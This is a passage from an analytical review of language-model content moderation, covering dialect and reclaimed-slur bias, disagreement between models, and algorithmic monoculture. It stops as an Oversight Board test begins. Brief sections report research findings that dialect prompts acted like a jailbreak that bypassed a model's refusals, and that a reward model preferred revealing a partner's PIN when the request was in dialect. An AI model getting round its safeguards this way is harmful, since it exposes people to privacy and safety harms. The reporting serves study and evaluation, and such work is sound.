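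The predictions about communities and policies are plausible, but neither paper offers evidence that they have come true. The technical argument is stronger, though it shows only that a prompt doesn't guarantee a model will apply a rule, and training manuals don't guarantee that human moderators will either. Neumann, Turk and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people's decisions. That conclusion depends less on whether models follow rules perfectly than on how their discretion compares with a person's.

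### Rules, standards and "rules by the millions"

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature has made the important decision in advance and the police officer only has to measure the car's speed. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. Rules are more predictable, but they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. Standards can fit the case better, but they give officials more power.

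*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to describe how Facebook replaced a standard with rules. In 2011 Facebook asked users to "grant each other mutual respect" in a section on hate speech that was about 50 words long. The section grew to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to about 1,300 in 2025. The newer versions define slurs and harmful stereotypes, list prohibited comparisons with insects and other animals, and make exceptions, for instance for users who quote a slur to condemn it.

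Keydar and colleagues argue that enforcement has moved in the opposite direction. A keyword filter applied its list mechanically, but a language model weighs context, as someone applying a standard would. They call the model's method "rules by the millions". In their account, each pattern the model learned in training works like a tiny rule, and a verdict comes from a huge number of these rules with different weights.

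In one example, Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and the antisemitic claim that nearly every major US television channel is Jewish-owned. Gemini labelled the claim hate speech. When they added "According to NYT", the label changed to not hate speech, and when they attributed the claim to Steve Bannon, it changed back. The definition didn't mention sources. They describe this as systematic sensitivity to context, in which the model responds to relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones. Three versions of one sentence can't establish that, but they show the model adding a distinction that its written rule doesn't contain.

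The phrase "rules by the millions" conveys the scale well but uses the word "rule" too loosely. People can read a legal rule beforehand, cite it in an appeal and campaign to repeal it, but they can't do any of this with a pattern inside a model. To a user, the system is more like a standard applied by an official whose reasons nobody can check. Keydar and colleagues accept much of this. They compare the system's unpredictability to that of standards and think its verdicts are even harder to explain.

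A model's discretion is probably more consistent than a human's. The annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study had detailed guidelines with examples, yet two of them still disagreed about intent in 29% of comparisons. Moderators working quickly through a queue are unlikely to do better. A single model, set to avoid randomness, will usually give the same verdict on the same text, and its operator can test it on thousands of old cases before using it.

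But a colleague can correct a moderator who has misunderstood a rule, and the moderator can take hard cases to the people who wrote the policy. A model's quirks also affect every post it reviews, while a moderator's affect only that person's share. The case against letting models use discretion is therefore stronger on contested questions, where users most need a reason they can dispute, than on routine ones, where they mainly need similar posts to be treated alike.

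### Different models, different verdicts

Even if each site's model is consistent, a post may also be removed on one site and kept on another with the same policy. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. They kept the 35 copies that were about equally accurate. On roughly 30% of texts, at least two of these copies gave conflicting verdicts. The copies sometimes disagreed about texts on which human annotators had been unanimous.

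The 30% figure is higher than the rate at which two randomly chosen copies would disagree, because it counts a text if even one of the 35 copies differs from the rest. These were also small classifiers that learned from labels and were never given a written rule. Still, Gomez and colleagues showed that some verdicts depended on chance differences in training that no user could discover from the finished system.

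In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven commercial and open systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. For the same hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap was especially wide for some targets, such as "woke people", as sentences attacking them averaged 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 on Mistral's.

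Two systems can give a sentence different scores and still reach the same verdict, since each has its own scale and threshold. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's service flags sentences that score above 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. But some of the gaps are too large for this to explain. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" averaged 0.96 on Mistral's service and 0.00 with GPT-4o. Mistral's service seems to have based its score on the group's name, while GPT-4o based its score on what the sentence said about the group.

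Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what definition each model would use on its own. Their results therefore show how much the choice of model matters when the instruction contains no definition, but not how much the models would still disagree if they all received the same policy.

A newer study suggests that models given the same policy disagree less, but still disagree sometimes. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the full policy of the social network Bluesky. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. Their agreement on posts that Bluesky had moderated was 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher on other posts.

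Where the two models differed, they often cited different parts of the policy. Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 found the same posts safe and cited the exceptions. Two human judges might disagree in the same way. The cited rule may not be what produced the verdict, which is true of any explanation a model gives. But when the models disagree about whether an exception applies, the policy's writers can at least see which sentence to clarify, which they couldn't learn from two different scores without explanations.

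### Newer models and quicker corrections

Defenders of policy-as-prompt can reply that models are improving and that the relevant comparison is with the systems platforms use today. Majumdar and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and compared newer models with the network's existing mix of software and human moderators. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, they measured precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that really broke the policy, and recall $R$, the share of violating posts that the system flagged. The F1 score combines them:

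$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system flagged no posts wrongly but found only 12% of the violations, for an F1 of 0.22. GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.41. None of the models flagged any of a further 1,000 posts from verified organisations.

Only about 27 of the random posts broke the policy, so these scores depend on few cases. Gemini 3.5 caught roughly 18 of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable posts. Whether that is better than Bluesky's system depends on how much worse a wrongful removal is than a missed violation, which F1 doesn't take into account.

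In the same study, models given only the names and short descriptions of the labels flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. Examples of past decisions worked about as well as written rules. With examples instead of the policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59, though at about three times the cost and time.

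This answers part of the criticism. Zhang and colleagues used rules of a sentence or two and accept that clearer ones might help, and newer models clearly do use a longer policy. But Majumdar and colleagues didn't reverse or delete a rule to see whether the verdicts changed accordingly. Bluesky's policy prohibits much that a model might reject anyway, such as threats and pornography, so a high score could still depend heavily on the model's own standards. Nobody has yet published a test of the newest models with rules that contradict their usual verdicts, such as those of a forum that allows crude insults but prohibits polite calls for discrimination.

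The choice of model also matters. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared models that accept written criteria on four datasets with different definitions of hate speech, and found that the relative performance of specialised decision models and commercial language models varied. Guard models may be a particularly poor choice for a site with unusual rules. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap. Together with DynaGuard's results, this suggests that training a model to recognise harm can make it less likely to apply a different definition.

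A platform that discovers a misreading can also correct the prompt the same afternoon by adding an exception, so OpenAI's estimate that policy changes take hours is believable for the edit itself. Neumann, Turk and colleagues reply that the real pace depends on the people who have to write, evaluate and try out the new prompt. Those people can't skip the evaluation. Palla and colleagues found that punctuation alone can change individual verdicts, so a new exception for hate speech might also change verdicts on harassment or self-harm.

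A model can recheck old cases quickly. With the full Bluesky policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images a minute, so it could recheck 4,000 of them in under an hour and a half. Deciding which of the changed verdicts are right is slower and still requires people who know what the rule was meant to do.

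## Are some dialects and communities wrongly flagged more often?

Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly found that automated systems flag some groups' acceptable speech more often than others'. The best-documented cases involve African American English and reclaimed slurs. When Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable Bluesky posts, each error lowered its F1 score by the same amount, whoever had written the post, so the score would not show whether the errors kept affecting the same people.

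African American English, which some researchers call African American Language, is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has over 30 million speakers and its own consistent grammar and pronunciation, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a study of six language models. For example, the "be" in "he be working" means that he works regularly. Use of the variety is only a rough guide to a speaker's race, since some African Americans don't use it and some other people do.

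Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, pairs everyday sentences in general American English and African American English, such as "I am not bothering anyone" and "I ain't bothering nobody". The meaning is the same, but a reader who doesn't know African American English may hear irritation in the second sentence. A classifier can make a similar mistake if most of the double negatives in its training examples came from quarrels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models that label the emotions in a text and found that the most accurate ones falsely reported anger and disgust more often in African American English than in general American English. Two GPT-based models also missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in African American English.

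Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use for pride or solidarity, can lead to the same kind of mistake. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the acceptable "We fought hard for queer rights." In 2021 its creators tested four systems, which correctly classified only 18 to 40% of the acceptable sentences with reclaimed slurs, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). The same systems classified harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

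### How equal accuracy can hide unequal silencing

The usual way to measure this kind of bias is to calculate the false-positive rate separately for each group. The difference between two groups' rates is the gap. Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts in African American English and 1,000 in Standard American English, and 100 posts in each set are hateful. These invented results give the same accuracy for both:

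| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Hateful posts missed | 10 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 2% |

The system is five times as likely to remove an acceptable post in African American English as one in the other dialect. A company that published only the system's accuracy could still say that it treats both dialects equally, because the system makes 100 mistakes in each set.

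Changing the threshold for flagging may not close the gap between dialects. Ghimire ran 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects through toxic-bert, a widely used older classifier. It flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except those at the extreme ends of the scale. But Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were acceptable, so some of the difference could come from tweets that were abusive.

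The measured gap in wrongful flags between dialects depends on how people labelled the posts. If annotators mistake a harmless post in African American English for an insult, a system that flags it is scored as correct, and the measured gap shrinks. Researchers can avoid this by translating text they already know to be harmless into the dialect, or by asking members of the community to label the posts.

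### What researchers found between 2019 and 2024

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that the labels in training data were part of the problem. In several widely used datasets, features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels. Models trained on this data learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites this work for a false-positive rate of up to 46% on the dialect.

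When Sap and colleagues then told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The wording of the tweets hadn't changed, so at least some of the earlier labels must have reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. But *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about a writer's race or dialect can also bring out an annotator's prejudices.

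Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was confined to a few datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then ran all five on new tweets from two sets of users. An earlier statistical model, built from tweet locations and census data, had identified one set's language as typical of Black neighbourhoods and the other's as typical of white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets offensive. Another labelled 18% and 8% abusive. The rate was significantly higher for the Black-aligned tweets in nine of eleven such comparisons.

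Nobody had labelled the new tweets, so these are differences in flagging rates, not error rates. The groups also differed in word use, with one reclaimed spelling of the n-word appearing in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. The disparity shrank in most cases but didn't disappear, which suggests that the classifiers were responding to more than a few taboo words.

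Both studies used classifiers trained for one task. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) instead tested language models, using a method they call matched guise probing. It adapts a long-used experiment in which linguists play listeners recordings of one speaker in two accents and ask what the speaker is like. Hofmann and colleagues gave models a text in African American English or Standard American English, in prompts that never mentioned race, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to different descriptions of the writer.

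Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that the models in the study, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's T5, associated African American English with words such as "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy". Newer models trained on human feedback expressed more positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but they still associated the dialect with negative ones. A company that tests its moderation model only by swapping "Black" and "white" in a sentence could therefore miss this bias. However, the study measured judgements about people, and a model that judges a writer negatively might still label the post correctly.

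### Newer models and a filter for image requests

Companies use reward models to score answers during post-training, so a bias in one of them could spread to every chatbot it helps to train. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. On the translated versions, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

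In one case, the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" and the reward model correctly preferred a refusal. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. But Mire and colleagues repeated this comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts by people, in which the African American English came from tweets, other online sources and transcribed speech. Only six of the models scored the standard version higher, and nine scored the African American English significantly higher. Clumsy translation may therefore partly explain the first result, as speakers of the dialect had rated one part of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The second test was unusual because the models scored each text without a prompt.

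*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also started from real usage, using 17,479 tweets in the dialect. A language model translated the tweets into standard English and then back into the dialect. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models favoured the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

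The study also asked the models whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral. A faulty translation could change the answer, so it counted only tweets that received the same label in the original and back-translated versions:

$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr\left(y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{SAE}} \mid y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{back}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the model's label for the original tweet (AAE), the standard English version (SAE) or the back-translation. A model whose labels didn't depend on dialect would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so 13 to 48% of these tweets received a different label in standard English. The two lowest-scoring models also often changed their label between two versions in African American English, so they were unreliable in general. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that African American English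 received the harsher label.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that screen requests to image generators, a task closer to moderation. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image captions in five English dialects. One small open classifier, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the standard versions, 32.4% of those in African American English and 43.8% of those in Chicano English. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English. The same request with phrases such as "soft light comin' through da window" scored 0.69, above the filter's threshold of 0.5.

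Kim and colleagues tested whether unusual spelling alone explained the effect by adding random typing errors to the standard captions until the errors had changed a numerical representation of the text as much as the dialect had. The errors didn't account for the effect. Not every dialect raised the rate, which stayed about the same for Indian English and fell to 8% for Jamaican English. A single figure for "non-standard English" would have hidden these differences.

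### Three slurs and nine systems

The most direct recent test of reclaimed slurs is the audit by Chance and Chang. It used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here meaning the anti-gay slur) and the b-word, a sexist insult. The posts and their labels came from an earlier study, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. In that study, 21 members of the targeted communities annotated the posts, at least six for each slur. The researchers recruited them through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and didn't claim they were representative.

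Annotators assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group, then judged whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or was not reclaimed. Chance and Chang merged the first two answers into "reclaimed", treated the third as "derogatory" and took the majority view as correct.

Chance and Chang tested four general models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat, a Llama model trained on chatbot conversations. They also tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used Perspective as the older baseline. When a moderation system could only flag a text, they counted a flag as a verdict of "derogatory".

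Annotators judged about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Llama Guard 3 flagged posts containing the n-word and f-word most often, even when the use was reclaimed, although its written definition of hate covers only content that demeans or dehumanises people.

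Purpose-built moderation systems were no better as a group than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it was built from, but WildGuard did worse than WildChat. Whether a post stays up could therefore depend on which model is used, as with hate speech in general.

The results also differed by slur. In the table below, agreement is corrected for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported as hate speech. Annotators answered that question twice, assuming first that the author was an insider and then an outsider.

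| Slur | Annotators' agreement on whether the use was reclaimed | Systems' agreement with the majority | Perspective's distance, insider author | Perspective's distance, outsider author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | Low, and below chance for some | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | Nearly all below chance; best 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

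Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed, but the table supports a more cautious reading. Annotators agreed no better than chance about the n-word, so a system could hardly match their majority except by luck. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the f-word. Perspective's scores are stronger evidence of a problem with the n-word, because they don't depend on whether the annotators agreed. It gave every post with the n-word an identity-attack score of at least 0.40, and its scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for an outsider than for a member of the group.

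Chance and Chang then gave the general models and OpenAI's service a prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's service improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Models repeated phrases from the prompt whichever label they chose, and "reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in their explanations for calling the n-word derogatory.

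The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the short prompt didn't include it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this information about the author rather than from the definitions.

ShieldGemma received a different change, an extra sentence in its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit. But its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The new sentence mostly made the model more lenient toward both kinds of use, which raised its F1 score because most of the posts contained reclaimed uses.

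GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024 and are well behind today's best models, which may understand context much better. WildGuard's developers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The results are still relevant to platforms that use small or older models to save money, but they don't show whether the newest models have the same problem.

### Other languages and mixed languages

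Most of this research concerns English. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, ran five open systems on test sentences in eleven languages. For each language they used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote it to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences.

The larger of two Qwen guard models missed 8.6% of the hateful sentences in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. PolyGuard, another guard model, wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language tested. It also missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic sentences, compared with 0.7% of the English ones. If PolyGuard moderated posts, Arabic speakers would lose more harmless posts and see more abuse than English speakers. These guard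 models normally check requests to chatbots, so the test used them outside their intended purpose.

A low false-positive rate does not by itself show that a filter treats a language's speakers fairly. In the same study, a simple keyword list flagged only 4.3% of the harmless Arabic sentences, compared with 52.7% of the harmless English ones, but it also missed every hateful Arabic sentence. It flagged so little because it contained few Arabic words that matched.

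Many people also switch between languages within a sentence or write one language in another's alphabet. Datasets usually cover one language at a time, so the error rates for this kind of writing are largely unknown. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which chatbots gave unsafe answers more often to requests that mixed languages than to requests in English. That research concerns chatbots' answers, but moderation models also have to detect harm in mixed-language text.

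### Can a model judge without knowing who is speaking?

Defenders of automated moderation can object that these tests require something no model could do. Whether a slur is acceptable often depends on who wrote it, which a model can't know if it receives only the text. The annotators for *IYKYK* faced the same difficulty. Two disagreed about a post joking about wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

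The objection is sound for some posts, but a system that doesn't know who wrote a post still has to assume something about the author. Perspective in effect assumed that people who used the n-word were outsiders, and a platform that relies on such scores adopts that assumption, intentionally or not. Other mistakes can be recognized without knowing anything about the author. "I ain't bothering nobody" is harmless whoever writes it. So is a British post about smoking that uses the f-word to mean cigarettes, but Perspective scored one such post far higher than the annotators thought right.

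An operator could instead tell the model who the author is, for example by adding the user's bio to the prompt. But anyone can claim to be Black or gay in a bio, including someone who wants to use slurs without consequences. Requiring proof would make people disclose their race or sexuality to a company to use a word. Guessing them from a person's dialect or followers would avoid having to ask, but it would be profiling, and some guesses would be wrong.

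Stating an identity can also backfire. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete sentences about race, gender, politics and religion, and collected over 24,000 responses. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or, for comparison, standard English.

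Qwen never refused. With Gemma, saying "Black" instead of "White" in the biography raised the estimated chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. Haq and Saldías defined refusal broadly, and only 38 of the 1,743 cases were outright refusals. In the rest, the model avoided the task in some other way, such as by asking for the full prompt.

They also report that dialect worked like a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, because refusals almost vanished when a prompt used dialect and no biography. For African American English, however, leaving out the biography seems to have made most of the difference. Prompts in that dialect led to 116 evasions, while standard English prompts without a biography led to 95. Refusing to complete a sentence is also a different decision from flagging a post, so the study gives reason for concern about identity statements but does not measure bias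 in moderation.

Another objection is that leniency also harms people. Those who face racist or homophobic abuse need systems to detect it, and a platform that raises its threshold for one dialect gives that dialect's speakers less protection from each other. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful image requests in some dialects, catching 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. ShieldGemma's extra sentence about reclaimed language also risked missing abuse.

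This is a good reason to report missed abuse alongside false positives for each group. It doesn't justify a high false-positive rate, because a system can have high rates of both errors, as PolyGuard did in Arabic. A better system would separate hateful from harmless posts more accurately within each dialect, which changing the threshold can't do.

People share these biases too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared annotators' ratings with their identities and their answers to questions about race, politics and free speech. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black statements as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black statements agreed more with these annotators' ratings than with other annotators'. Replacing the software with hired reviewers would therefore not remove the bias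 and might not reduce it.

A model applies its bias to every post it reviews, but engineers can retrain it in ways that are impossible with a person. When Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on equal numbers of examples from standard English and the five dialects, the dialect penalty disappeared. Many dialects have few examples available, but showing the model those examples more often during training produced most of the benefit.

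## Can reliance on a few models fix norms in place or spread them across borders?

Retraining can remove a bias that engineers have found and measured. But the acceptability of a word can change, as reclaimed slurs show. If it changes after developers have collected a model's training data, the model may keep applying the older standard. Norm entrenchment occurs when a standard persists because systems keep applying it after the people it governs have changed or disputed it.

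Reliance on language models could fix norms in place in several ways. A model learns from old text, so its standards may lag behind those of the people it judges. Many organisations may use the same few models, leaving speakers fewer places that apply a different standard. People may also adapt their speech to a model, and developers may then train the next model on that adapted speech. The evidence is much stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others, and much of it comes from fields other than moderation.

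### Old text and changing norms

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called the lag between models and society "value-lock". A model's training text spans many years, so a recent change in usage accounts for only a small part of it. If a collection contains 900,000 hostile uses of a word and 100,000 friendly ones, people would have to add 800,000 friendly uses and no hostile ones before friendly uses made up half the total. This lag is a risk but not inevitable, because a model can often tell hostile from friendly uses by context, and developers can favour recent text.

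The study of challenged books offers some indirect evidence. Yu and colleagues drew their titles from American Library Association records of complaints made between 2000 and 2023. A book can be listed even if the complaint failed. News stories about the complaint stay online, and a model trained on them may add a warning years later.

The size of the effect depended on the prompt. When asked to explain, for a library catalogue, why people had challenged a book, the model gave warnings 19 percentage points more often for challenged books than for others, but that prompt itself mentioned the controversy. The gap was 5.8 points when the model was asked only whether the book was a good one to read, and 2.7 points when it was asked for a plot summary. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare old complaints with recent ones, so their results can't show that a warning outlasts the dispute behind it.

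Commercial models can also change within weeks, so relying on them may not fix norms in place for long. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. But between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion, having refused none on that subject before, and GPT-4.1's refusals rose soon afterwards.

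The researchers repeated the request for "History of abortion" 100 times and got 100 refusals, but none for an unrelated article on skilled workers, so chance doesn't explain the abortion refusals. OpenAI had announced no change to its abortion policy. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues treat the connection as speculation. The models' explanations were little help. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated many longer articles in full.

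These results suggest that a model's standard can change within weeks without notice. That is a different problem from freezing norms at the date of the training data, and it counts against the idea that models do so.

### One model in five venues

A mistaken standard does less harm if the speaker can go somewhere that doesn't apply it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Others extend it to similar models that make the same errors. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that monoculture arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. General models that anyone can adapt make sharing even easier. Perspective was an early example of monoculture in moderation.

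Suppose five venues each wrongly reject 2% of acceptable texts. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given text is $0.02^5$, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use one model in the same way, the chance is 2 in 100. For a million acceptable texts, the expected results are:

| | Five independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that all five venues reject | 0.003 | 20,000 |
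| Texts that at least one venue rejects | about 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A shared model produces the same number of wrongful rejections as independent systems, but concentrates them on 20,000 texts that no venue will publish. Independent systems spread them over about 96,000 texts, nearly all of which the other four venues would accept. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, but even a small overlap in their errors matters. If a tenth of each system's errors fell on texts that all five got wrong, every venue would reject about 2,000 of the million texts.

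Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this overlap by comparing how often all $k$ systems fail the same person with how often that would happen if their failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

A score of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than chance would predict. In the example above, the shared model scores $0.02 / 0.02^5$, or 6.25 million.

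Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 about "algorithmic leviathans" that could shut the same people out of a whole sector. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that this worry fails for hiring, because the number of jobs is fixed. If several firms use the same ranking, one hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up. The same number of people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

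This reply doesn't carry over well to moderation. A comment section has no fixed number of places, and it removes every comment whose score crosses the threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, applicants would be more likely to get a job when the firms used different algorithms. They object that this assumes extra jobs, which is unrealistic for employment but realistic for comments. Their argument works better for a grant programme with a fixed budget, or a magazine with room for three stories.

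Hedden and Raghavan also think a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find and correct, because outcomes depend on one ranking rather than on how many rankings interact. The same should hold for moderation, at least where outsiders can test the model. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate for each member using it alone. Testing a model's accuracy at a single venue is therefore not enough to decide whether every venue should adopt it.

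### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Venues that buy models from different companies may still make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. If this holds for moderation, better models will make fewer mistakes, but venues will be more likely to share the mistakes that remain.

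The same researchers simulated 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak and would have done badly with any sensible employer, so the 20% isn't a measure of error.

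Using several models at once may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote it.

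All these questions had a right answer, or would have one eventually. Commercial models seem to disagree more about contested speech, as they did about the hateful sentences in Fasching and Lelkes's study. Dai and colleagues also found little overlap between the subjects that different models refused.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make outcomes more alike and got mixed results. Systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people, but systems built on the same general model didn't always do so. Their failures coincided more when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the shared model than when they retrained the model itself. Policy-as-prompt may have a similar effect, since a written prompt also leaves the shared model unchanged, but the experiment didn't include prompts.

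The case against monoculture is strongest where platforms use the same model with similar instructions and thresholds. When several companies' models compete, there is more room for platforms to differ on what is acceptable, although users seldom know which model a platform uses.

### A test of political criticism

A widely used model could also carry one country's limits on speech into another. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests this most directly. In March 2026 the Board sent requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. One prompt asked for a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution, and another asked for a satirical limerick.

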